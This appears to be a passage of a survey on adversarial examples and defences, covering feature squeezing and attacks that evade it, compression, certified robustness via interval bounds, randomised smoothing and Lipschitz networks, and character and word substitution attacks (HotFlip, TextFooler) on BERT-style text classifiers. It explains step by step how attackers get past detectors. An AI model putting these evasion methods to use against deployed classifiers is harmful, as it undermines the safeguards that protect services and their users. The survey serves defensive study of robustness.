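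*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why earlier tests were misleading. Blurring and compression barely change an image, so an attacker can treat their slope as 1 with little error. That approximation is poor for diffusion purifiers, which considerably change even images that have not been attacked. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent response.

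*NADD* (2026) tests a new purifier with PGD averaged over 20 random runs, close to what Lee and Kim recommend, but notes that full gradients still require a lot of computation because denoising can take several hundred steps. This burden limits researchers testing a defence as much as attackers, and *Keep It Real* (2025) warns against mistaking it for robustness.

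## Can feature squeezing detect altered images?

Feature squeezing detects most altered images from attackers who don't know about it, but attackers who do can evade it, usually by making larger changes. Xu, Evans and Qi, who introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), argue that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room for changes nobody notices. For example, people can read a handwritten digit in black and white, without shades of grey.

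Feature squeezing removes some of an image's detail, so many slightly different images become identical. The defence classifies each image before and after squeezing and rejects it if the two predictions differ too much. It doesn't change or retrain the classifier.

### Three ways to squeeze an image

The simplest squeezer stores each pixel value v, between 0 and 1, with fewer bits. For b bits, it computes

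q(v) = round(v · (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Reducing pixels to one bit rounds every value to 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.10 to 0.40, it still rounds to 0. But raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 flips it from 0 to 1, so rounding turns a change of 0.10 into a change of 1. One bit works well for MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white, but photographs need more bits. With four bits, pixels on the 0–255 scale round to one of 16 values spaced 17 apart. Pixels at 120 and 127 both round to 119, while a pixel at 128 rounds to 136.

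Median smoothing applies the median filter from feature denoising directly to the pixels. If the four values in a 2×2 window are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, Xu and colleagues use the larger of the two middle values, 0.3, which removes the white dot (the pixel with value 1.0).

Non-local smoothing searches a larger area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel, and averages them. Noise differs from patch to patch, so averaging mostly cancels it out while preserving edges.

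The table gives a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on squeezed images. The attackers had full access to the network but didn't know about the squeezing. Both Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed for a chosen label. One kept the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation small, and the other changed few pixels.

| Squeezer | Unaltered | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
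| Four bits | 93.1% | 21% | 84% | 7% |
| Median, 2×2 | 89.3% | 38% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local | 91.2% | 27% | 84% | 11% |

Rounding removes small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few, which median smoothing handles well.

Xu and colleagues advise against relying on a squeezer alone. An attacker who knows about one-bit rounding could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The picture would look plain grey, but rounding would turn it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose. Comparing the model's predictions before and after squeezing exposes this attack.

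### The detection rule and its results

To compare the two predictions, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With s(x) for the squeezed image, the score is

‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) before squeezing and (0.2, 0.8) after, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The score ranges from 0 to 2. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score, because different squeezers undo different attacks.

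The detector rejects images whose score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold without using adversarial examples, so that at most 5% of a sample of unaltered images exceeded it. They then tested the detector on other images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using eleven attacks, though not every attack on every dataset. The detection rates count only altered images that fooled the classifier.

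| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Altered images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One bit, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five bits, median, non-local | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | Five bits, median, non-local | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detector caught at least 91% of the examples from each Carlini-Wagner attack, but it did much worse against simpler attacks. It caught only 21% of successful FGSM examples on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. When FGSM ran in small steps, the detector caught 55% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet.

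Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks escape detection because they make larger changes. That could explain the FGSM results, but it doesn't fit the small-step version. On CIFAR-10, the small-step version changed brightness by at most 2 levels, and its changes had a smaller ℓ2 norm than those of the Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack, which the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

A false-alarm rate near 5% would be a burden in practice. If 100 of 100,000 images were altered, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 85 of them but also reject about 4,900 unaltered images. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1.3% reduced detection on CIFAR-10 to 62%. At the same false-alarm rate, MagNet, a detector that uses a trained autoencoder instead of fixed filters, caught 50%. On MNIST, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, MagNet caught 96% and squeezing caught 79%.

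### Attackers who search for images that pass

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. Their attacker knew the network, the squeezers and the threshold. The attack looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation using gradients from two copies of the network, one of which receives the median-smoothed image. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack leaves it out of this calculation and then checks whether each candidate passes the full detector, including rounding. It restarts from random points to find more candidates.

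The attack on the full detector succeeded on every image. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the successful perturbations.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (one bit for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median (3×3 for MNIST, 2×2 for CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding and 2×2 median, with detection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation only slightly above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 defeated the detector. The altered images had an average detection score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the originals, so no threshold could have separated them well. The MNIST result is less convincing because its perturbations had a norm of 4.76, equivalent to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white, though He and colleagues call them very small.

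Combining three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 also added little protection, raising the perturbation an attacker needed only from 0.11 to 0.18. One likely reason is that attacks transfer between detectors. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

In a later version of their paper, Xu and colleagues ran this attack against their own MNIST detector. Its threshold was 0.0029, far stricter than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had targeted. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when it had to produce the least likely label. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.3, these rates fell to 1% and 0%. Xu and colleagues concede that squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation", but argue that it makes the attacker's task much harder.

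The 1% figure probably overstates the protection, because Xu and colleagues clipped perturbations to the limit only after generating them. An attacker would search within the limit from the start, and Shirian and colleagues found that clipping afterwards can make an attack far less successful. One-bit rounding does still protect MNIST images, since a change of 0.3 can't flip a pixel that is close to black or white. It doesn't protect photographs in the same way, because they contain many intermediate values. Xu and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

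Choosing the rounding cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. The rate rose to 47% when the attacker prepared for three different cutoffs at once, though many of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

### Stronger perturbations without knowledge of the squeezers

An attacker can evade the detector without optimising against it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) attacked only the classifier, using the Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher κ, the margin by which the wrong label must outscore all others. They then ran the resulting images through Xu and colleagues' detector.

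Suppose squeezing reduces the wrong label's lead by 8. If the lead was 5, the label changes back and the detection score is high. If the lead was 30, it shrinks only to 22. The wrong label's probability is then close to 1 both before and after squeezing, so the detection score is almost 0.

The table gives results for the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the altered image and the detector does not flag it. The perturbation sizes are for the untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts.

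| Margin κ | Success, any wrong label | Success, least likely label | Average ℓ2 norm | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0% | 0.27 | 8 levels |
| 30 | 78% | 6% | 0.71 | 19 levels |
| 50 | 96% | 94% | 1.42 | 33 levels |
| 70 | 100% | 100% | 2.83 | 62 levels |

Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but they didn't test this with viewers, and at κ = 50 the ℓ2 norm is almost three times the usual budget. The first row is more worrying for the defence, because a third of the images evaded detection with a perturbation well within that budget. Xu and colleagues had missed this weakness because they ran the Carlini-Wagner attacks only with chosen target labels, which are much harder to reach than any wrong label.

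Adding an ℓ1 penalty to the search, which favours changing fewer pixels, made evasion even easier. On CIFAR-10, it raised success at κ = 10 from 32% to 46%. On MNIST, it raised success at κ = 20 from 15% to 80%, but the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### JPEG compression and other transformations

JPEG compression also discards fine detail, and websites often apply it. Its effect on altered images depends on the attack. Xu and colleagues cite a test by Kurakin and colleagues in which even very strong compression undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples that changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) reports that few examples from two black-box attacks, SimBA and SimBA-DCT, survived compression, while most from the paper's own attack, ECLIPSE, kept nearly all their effect.

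Another transformation, principal component analysis, keeps only the main directions in which a set of images varies. Xu and colleagues object that this destroys the spatial layout that image networks rely on. Attackers who know about a transformation can usually include it in their search for a perturbation. If the transformation involves rounding, they can usually approximate its slope, as Athalye and colleagues did.

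Compression can even help an attacker who gets access to the image after it is compressed. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on compressed images. They argue that compression reduces the correct label's lead over the other labels, so a smaller perturbation can change the prediction. To check this, they varied 100 correctly classified images in two directions, one following the gradient and one random. As they lowered the JPEG quality, the network classified fewer of the variations correctly, and the correct label's average lead shrank.

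The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 when both attacks had the same budget.

| Attack and budget | Original image | JPEG image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% |
| FGSM, 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| PGD, 0.02 | 28.5% | 22.1% |

Compression also made adversarially trained networks less accurate under attack. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, one MeanSparse network was 42.6% accurate on original CIFAR-100 images and 37.2% accurate on compressed ones.

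These effects are modest, and some of the drop may be ordinary damage from compression. On ImageNet, stronger JPEG compression alone reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3% to 54.7%. The attacker's budget is also measured from the compressed image, so the total change from the original can exceed the stated budget. Evans and colleagues report a much larger effect on ImageNet, with FGSM leaving accuracy at 15.5% on original images and 1.5% on compressed ones, but their default settings gave the attack twice the budget on compressed images. Their results also conflict in places. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, PGD was more effective without compression, leaving accuracy at 0.01%, compared with 4.7% with compression.

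It matters whether images are compressed before or after the attack. When Evans and colleagues compressed images after an FGSM attack, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 45.9%. Feature squeezing also comes after the attack, so their finding mainly concerns systems where someone can edit the compressed file before the model reads it.

### What other detectors have achieved

Other kinds of detector have had similar trouble. Some compare the model's internal values with those for normal images, as Ma and colleagues did for medical scans, and others train a second network to recognise adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detection methods they examined, even without access to the model's weights. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties these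 methods relied on are not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

Newer detectors have reportedly done better against attackers who know about them. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical test that checks a batch of images together. With ten images, its detection rate was 82% against a version of PGD designed to evade it. Such a test suits a service that receives many altered images from one source, but not a service that has to judge a single image.

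In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) scale each pixel value to a whole number and round it to a neighbouring prime. A secret key determines whether they round up or down, so 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares how the image relates to its neighbours before and after rounding. It was right 84% to 90% of the time against attackers who knew everything except the key. This is promising, but the designers ran the adaptive attacks themselves, and many defences tested this way were later broken.

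### Where squeezing is still useful

Feature squeezing can still detect altered images with little computation when attackers don't know about it, though it misses some common attacks. Kaul and colleagues tested a basic version with one median filter on CIFAR-10. Its detection accuracy was 83% for AutoAttack examples, 74% for PGD, 61% for FGSM and 54% for universal perturbations, compared with 50% for guessing. *A Review on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Image Classification Models* (Naik, Savant and Maas, 2025) recommends feature squeezing for lightweight applications and content moderation but includes no original tests of it.

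The full CIFAR-10 detector runs the classifier only four times per image, so it needs far less computation than diffusion purification. Squeezing can also be added to an adversarially trained network. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, accuracy was 14.8% for an adversarially trained network, 87.6% for an ordinary network with one-bit rounding, and 94.2% for the two defences combined. The attackers in this test didn't know about the rounding.

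An online service could also use squeezing to notice attacks in progress. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 22% of altered images that had failed to fool the classifier, compared with 5% of unaltered ones. The 22% is rough because it comes from only 27 failed attacks. If a similar rate holds for black-box attacks that rely on many queries, an attacker's account would have an unusually high number of flagged images.

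## Can a prediction be proved stable?

Researchers can prove that a model's prediction for a particular image or text is stable, but so far only against small changes. The proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius, will change the prediction. Image certificates usually measure this size in the ℓ2 norm, while text certificates count changed words or characters. Many defences that looked robust in tests later failed against better attacks, but a correct certificate holds against every attack within its radius.

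Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. If a model has a certified accuracy of 50% and is 70% accurate under the best known attack, nobody knows whether adversarial examples exist for the 20% of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack but cannot certify.

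A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The certificate also applies to the image the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the model must give the original image the same label. An attacker who exceeds the budget might obtain a wrong label with its own valid certificate.

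A linear classifier's prediction is provably stable against any perturbation smaller than the ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, which is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. If the classifier has 3,072 weights of ±0.01 and the score w·x + b is 0.5, that distance is 0.5/0.554, or about 0.90. Neural networks have no such simple formula.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier decides whether any adversarial example exists within a given radius of an input. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If a perturbation can switch 30 of these units on or off, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and the network computes a different linear function for each. Exact verifiers search these combinations with logic solvers or integer programming and can skip many of them, but the worst-case search time still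 grows exponentially with the number of such units.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had yet scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods are faster because they overestimate what the attacker can do. They never certify an unstable prediction, but they may fail to certify a stable one.

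### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is a conservative method that computes the lowest and highest value each unit could take. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 0.6 and 0.4 and computes

max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2)

Suppose a unit in the first layer computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.2). For the input x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, its output is 0.2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. The sum is lowest at 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 and highest at 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the output lies between 0 and 0.7. The next layer takes this range as its input, and so on up to the class scores. If the score for "cat" is at least 1.2 and every other score is at most 0.9, no change within the budget can alter the prediction from "cat".

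The ranges are often much too wide because the method ignores how neurons depend on one another. If a second neuron does the same calculation and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true difference is always 0, but the computed range is −0.7 to 0.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the approximation must include every activation that a real input produces, but may also include activations that no real input produces. In a deep network, the excess can build up until the final ranges overlap and the method can't prove that the prediction is stable.

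Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow by using gradient descent to lower a worst-case loss. They compute this loss from the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bounds on all the others. Suppose the correct label is "cat" and the actual scores are 2 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", while the worst-case scores are 1.2 and 0.9. The ordinary loss is 0.20 and the worst-case loss is 0.55. The worst-case loss is never lower than the highest loss an attacker can cause, which PGD may underestimate in adversarial training.

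Training against bounds can restrict a network severely. Cohen and colleagues quote Wong and colleagues, who used a different kind of bound and found that many of their networks' weights became exactly zero.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It turns any classifier into a new, smoothed classifier, which returns whichever label the original would most often give to noisy copies of the image. Lecuyer and colleagues first used it to obtain certificates, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that the method can guarantee. Their procedure works as follows:

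1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, classify them, and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability under noise. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, return the label and the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

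The general formula for the radius uses p and an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. The other labels together can't have a probability above 1 − p, so the procedure sets q = 1 − p, and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ = 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". Then p is about 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and the ℓ2 radius is about 0.64.

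The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the perturbation is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap heavily, so the label's share can't fall far. The worst possible classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and the share then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 can reduce the share for "cat" from 90% to no lower than 75%. A perturbation with a norm of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, and the predicted label might change.

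A radius of 0.64 is modest. On a CIFAR-10 image, it covers a change of just under 3 brightness levels in all 3,072 values. Changing them all by 8 levels, the usual ℓ∞ budget, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Certifying a radius that large with σ = 0.5 would require p to be about 0.9997.

### What the noisy copies cost

The guarantee is statistical, because misleading random noise can produce a false certificate. The chance of this is at most 0.1% per certificate, so 10,000 certificates would contain at most about ten false ones on average. A correct certificate rules out every successful perturbation within the radius, so the 0.1% is not the share of perturbations that succeed. The probabilistic training of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, aims only to make most random perturbations fail.

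Certification with 100,000 copies per image took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours at that speed.

Using fewer copies also lowers the largest radius that the procedure can certify. Even if every copy gets the same label, that maximum is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000.

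A prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the vote almost a tie, and so force many more abstentions, with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as approximately linear near each image and calculates how noise passes through it. The paper reports that this makes certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing.

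### Removing the noise before classification

Smoothing works well only if the original classifier can recognise very noisy images. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 127 brightness levels. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead used a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because it holds for any classifier, including one made by combining these two models.

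Carlini and colleagues use almost the same components as DiffPure, but their guarantee comes from the vote over many noisy copies. They also run the diffusion model only once per copy instead of in many small steps, which is much faster and makes the classifier more accurate. They suggest that each additional step adds noise and so destroys information about the original image.

The table gives certified accuracies, using the best noise level for each radius. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images.

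| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Training on noisy images, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

The denoiser probably explains only part of the gain, because the 2022 classifiers were also much stronger and were trained on extra data. The advantage disappears at large radii. An earlier method that trained several networks together had already reached 23.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 3.0.

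Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoised images still differ from those the classifier was trained on. The diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, so any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by σ. Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They use a PGD-like search to find noise that the denoiser handles badly, then train on the results. They report the best certified accuracy so far on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

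### Choosing the noise for each image

No single noise level suits every radius. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network with σ = 0.12 was 83% accurate on unaltered images but had no certificates at a radius of 0.5. A network with σ = 1.0 was only 47% accurate on unaltered images but had certificates for 14% of images at a radius of 1.5.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to set the noise level σ for each image. The usual proof would fail if a perturbation could change this choice, so they smooth and certify the second network too. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their chances of error add up. Certifying an image took about 23 seconds, compared with 14 for standard smoothing, both with 10,000 noisy copies.

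The next table gives their ImageNet results. The first two rows use Carlini and colleagues' method.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues' network beat an earlier variable-noise method at most radii. But a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their network up to a radius of 1.5, so choosing the noise per image helps mainly if one model also has to cover larger radii. In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already reported 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, which is also higher than the network's result. They combined diffusion purification with a second, local round of smoothing.

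### Networks whose output can't change quickly

A network can also have a certificate built into its design. Its Lipschitz constant K is the most that its score can change per unit of change in the input. For a classifier with two labels and a score g(x), the certified radius is |g(x)| / K. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a network with a known K can certify an image by running once. The certificate is also deterministic, so there is no chance of error from random sampling.

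Computing K exactly is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) points out, so no known method is fast for all networks. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe value, but it is usually far too high. If each of ten layers can double a change, the product is 1,024, and a score of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.0005.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem with a network in which no layer can enlarge a change. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, it shifts some features sideways or up and down instead of using ordinary convolutions. Every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants is also at most 1. Earlier networks of this type stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt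 kept improving up to about two billion weights.

On CIFAR-10, the best version had a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 68.6% at a radius of 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing still did better, with 79.3% at 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. The gap is wider on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks there from 14.2% to 22.4% at a radius of 1.0, which is less than half of what smoothing achieved in 2022.

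All these certified accuracies are far below the accuracies measured under attack. The *RobustBench* leader for CIFAR-10 scores 87.3% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with a certified accuracy of 65.5% for a different model. Because the models differ, the gap doesn't show how many adversarial examples the attacks have missed.

### Why smoothing is weak against ℓ∞ changes

Gaussian smoothing is poorly suited to the ℓ∞ budgets that most image tests use. Cohen and colleagues proved that knowing only how often a classifier returns each label under noise is not enough to certify any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm above R, because some classifier with the same label frequencies would change its prediction.

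An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every value to change by ε, and if an input has d values, such a perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. A certificate with ℓ2 radius R therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about a third of one brightness level in each value. The usual budget of 4 levels requires a radius of about 6.1. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, the procedure can't certify a radius above about 3.8, even if every copy gets the same label.

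On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8 levels requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' network had a certified accuracy of 8.8% at a radius of 1.75. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have a certified accuracy of 10%, because it would be right on 10% of the test images and no perturbation could change its answer.

Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make this worse, because people and networks can recognise a larger picture through stronger noise. Cohen and colleagues show that if the classifier first averages each block of four pixels, doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same.

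Other kinds of noise can help with other norms. For ℓ1 perturbations of radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists earlier certified accuracies of 59.4% with uniform noise and at most 38.8% with Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharper peak than a bell curve. For ℓ∞ perturbations, interval bounds fit more naturally because they start from the exact range allowed for each pixel. However, Sun and colleagues note that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models.

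## How do small edits to characters and words fool text classifiers, and what stops them?

Changing a few letters or words can make most text classifiers give a wrong label. But many published attacks also change the meaning or make the text read oddly, and far fewer succeed when the attacker must preserve meaning and grammar. Spelling correction helps against changed letters, but changed words are harder to stop, and most defences against them have been tested only on standard attacks.

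### Edits can't be infinitely small

Text is discrete, so the small steps of PGD have no direct counterpart. Language models turn each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a short step along that gradient usually leads to a list that matches no token. The attacker can still use the gradient to rank possible edits by how much each would probably raise the loss.

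How a typo splits a word depends on the model's vocabulary of tokens. BERT, a Google language model that many researchers use as a text classifier, has a fixed vocabulary. Its tokenizer takes the longest token that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the rest. If the vocabulary contains "wonderful", the model receives a single token that often appeared in praise during training. The misspelling "wonderfvl" has no entry, so the tokenizer might split it into "wonder", "f", "v" and "l".

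### Ranking letter swaps by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that processes text one character at a time. Its input stores each character as a list with one entry per letter or symbol of the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1, and all others are 0. Replacing character a with b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by approximately

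∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "The plot is dull" as negative. The gradient entries at the second letter of "dull" are 0.1 for "u", 0.9 for "o", 0.7 for "v" and 0.2 for "x". Replacing "u" should therefore raise the loss by about 0.8 with "o", 0.6 with "v" and 0.1 with "x". HotFlip rejects "doll" because a real word is more likely to change the meaning, so it picks "dvll".

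HotFlip uses one gradient computation to rank every possible character swap at every position. Trying the swaps one by one would take 13,800 queries for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each and adds another edit. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because each shifts the remaining letters of the word by one place.

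Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news reports into four topics. The attack was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters but needed to change only 4.2% on average. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the reports, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong label with at least 90% confidence. In one report, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". People were much less affected, with a median accuracy of 87.5% on unaltered reports and 85.7% on altered ones.

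The classifier's internal values help explain the errors. After "local" became "loral", the known words with the most similar values were "moral" and "coral". After "talk" became "taln", they were "tall" and "tale", so in both cases the model in effect processed a different word.

### Replacing words with synonyms

HotFlip can also rank word swaps, but swapping a word is much more likely to change the meaning than swapping a letter. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps per text, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the predicted label to positive.

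TextFooler succeeds much more often, with looser limits on similarity and no fixed limit on the number of words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for a black-box attacker who sees the classifier's scores. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. Rank the words by this change, leaving out common ones such as "the".
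2. For the most important word, find up to 50 words with similar embeddings and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Try each candidate in the text. Discard it if a separate model, which turns whole sentences into lists of numbers, finds that the new text is too different from the old one.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and go on to the next word.

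A classifier might label the invented review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" positive with a probability of 0.90. Deleting "acting" lowers this to 0.82, so TextFooler gives that word an importance of 0.08. Deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.35 and turns the label negative. Because the label changes, TextFooler also adds the rise in the probability of "negative", from 0.10 to 0.65, so the importance is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. It then tries synonyms for "superb". The probability of "positive" is 0.92 with "excellent", 0.86 with "outstanding", and 0.44 with "splendid". Only "splendid" turns the label negative, and that version is an adversarial example because a reader would still call it positive.

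The table gives the results for BERT on 1,000 texts of each kind.

| Texts | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
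| News topics (AG) | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler changed about three words in a typical one-sentence review. The choice of words matters a lot, since BERT's accuracy on these reviews fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random.

The fake-news figure overstates the practical danger. TextFooler easily made the classifier label real articles as fake, but making it label fake articles as real was much harder, which is what someone spreading false stories would want. The altered texts also transferred poorly between models. Other classifiers still labelled 75% to 90% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, so an attacker usually needs to query the target model.

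### Do the altered texts still mean the same?

An altered text is an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label. Jin and colleagues had two people judge 100 altered film reviews. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time, and rated their similarity in meaning at 0.91 out of 1.

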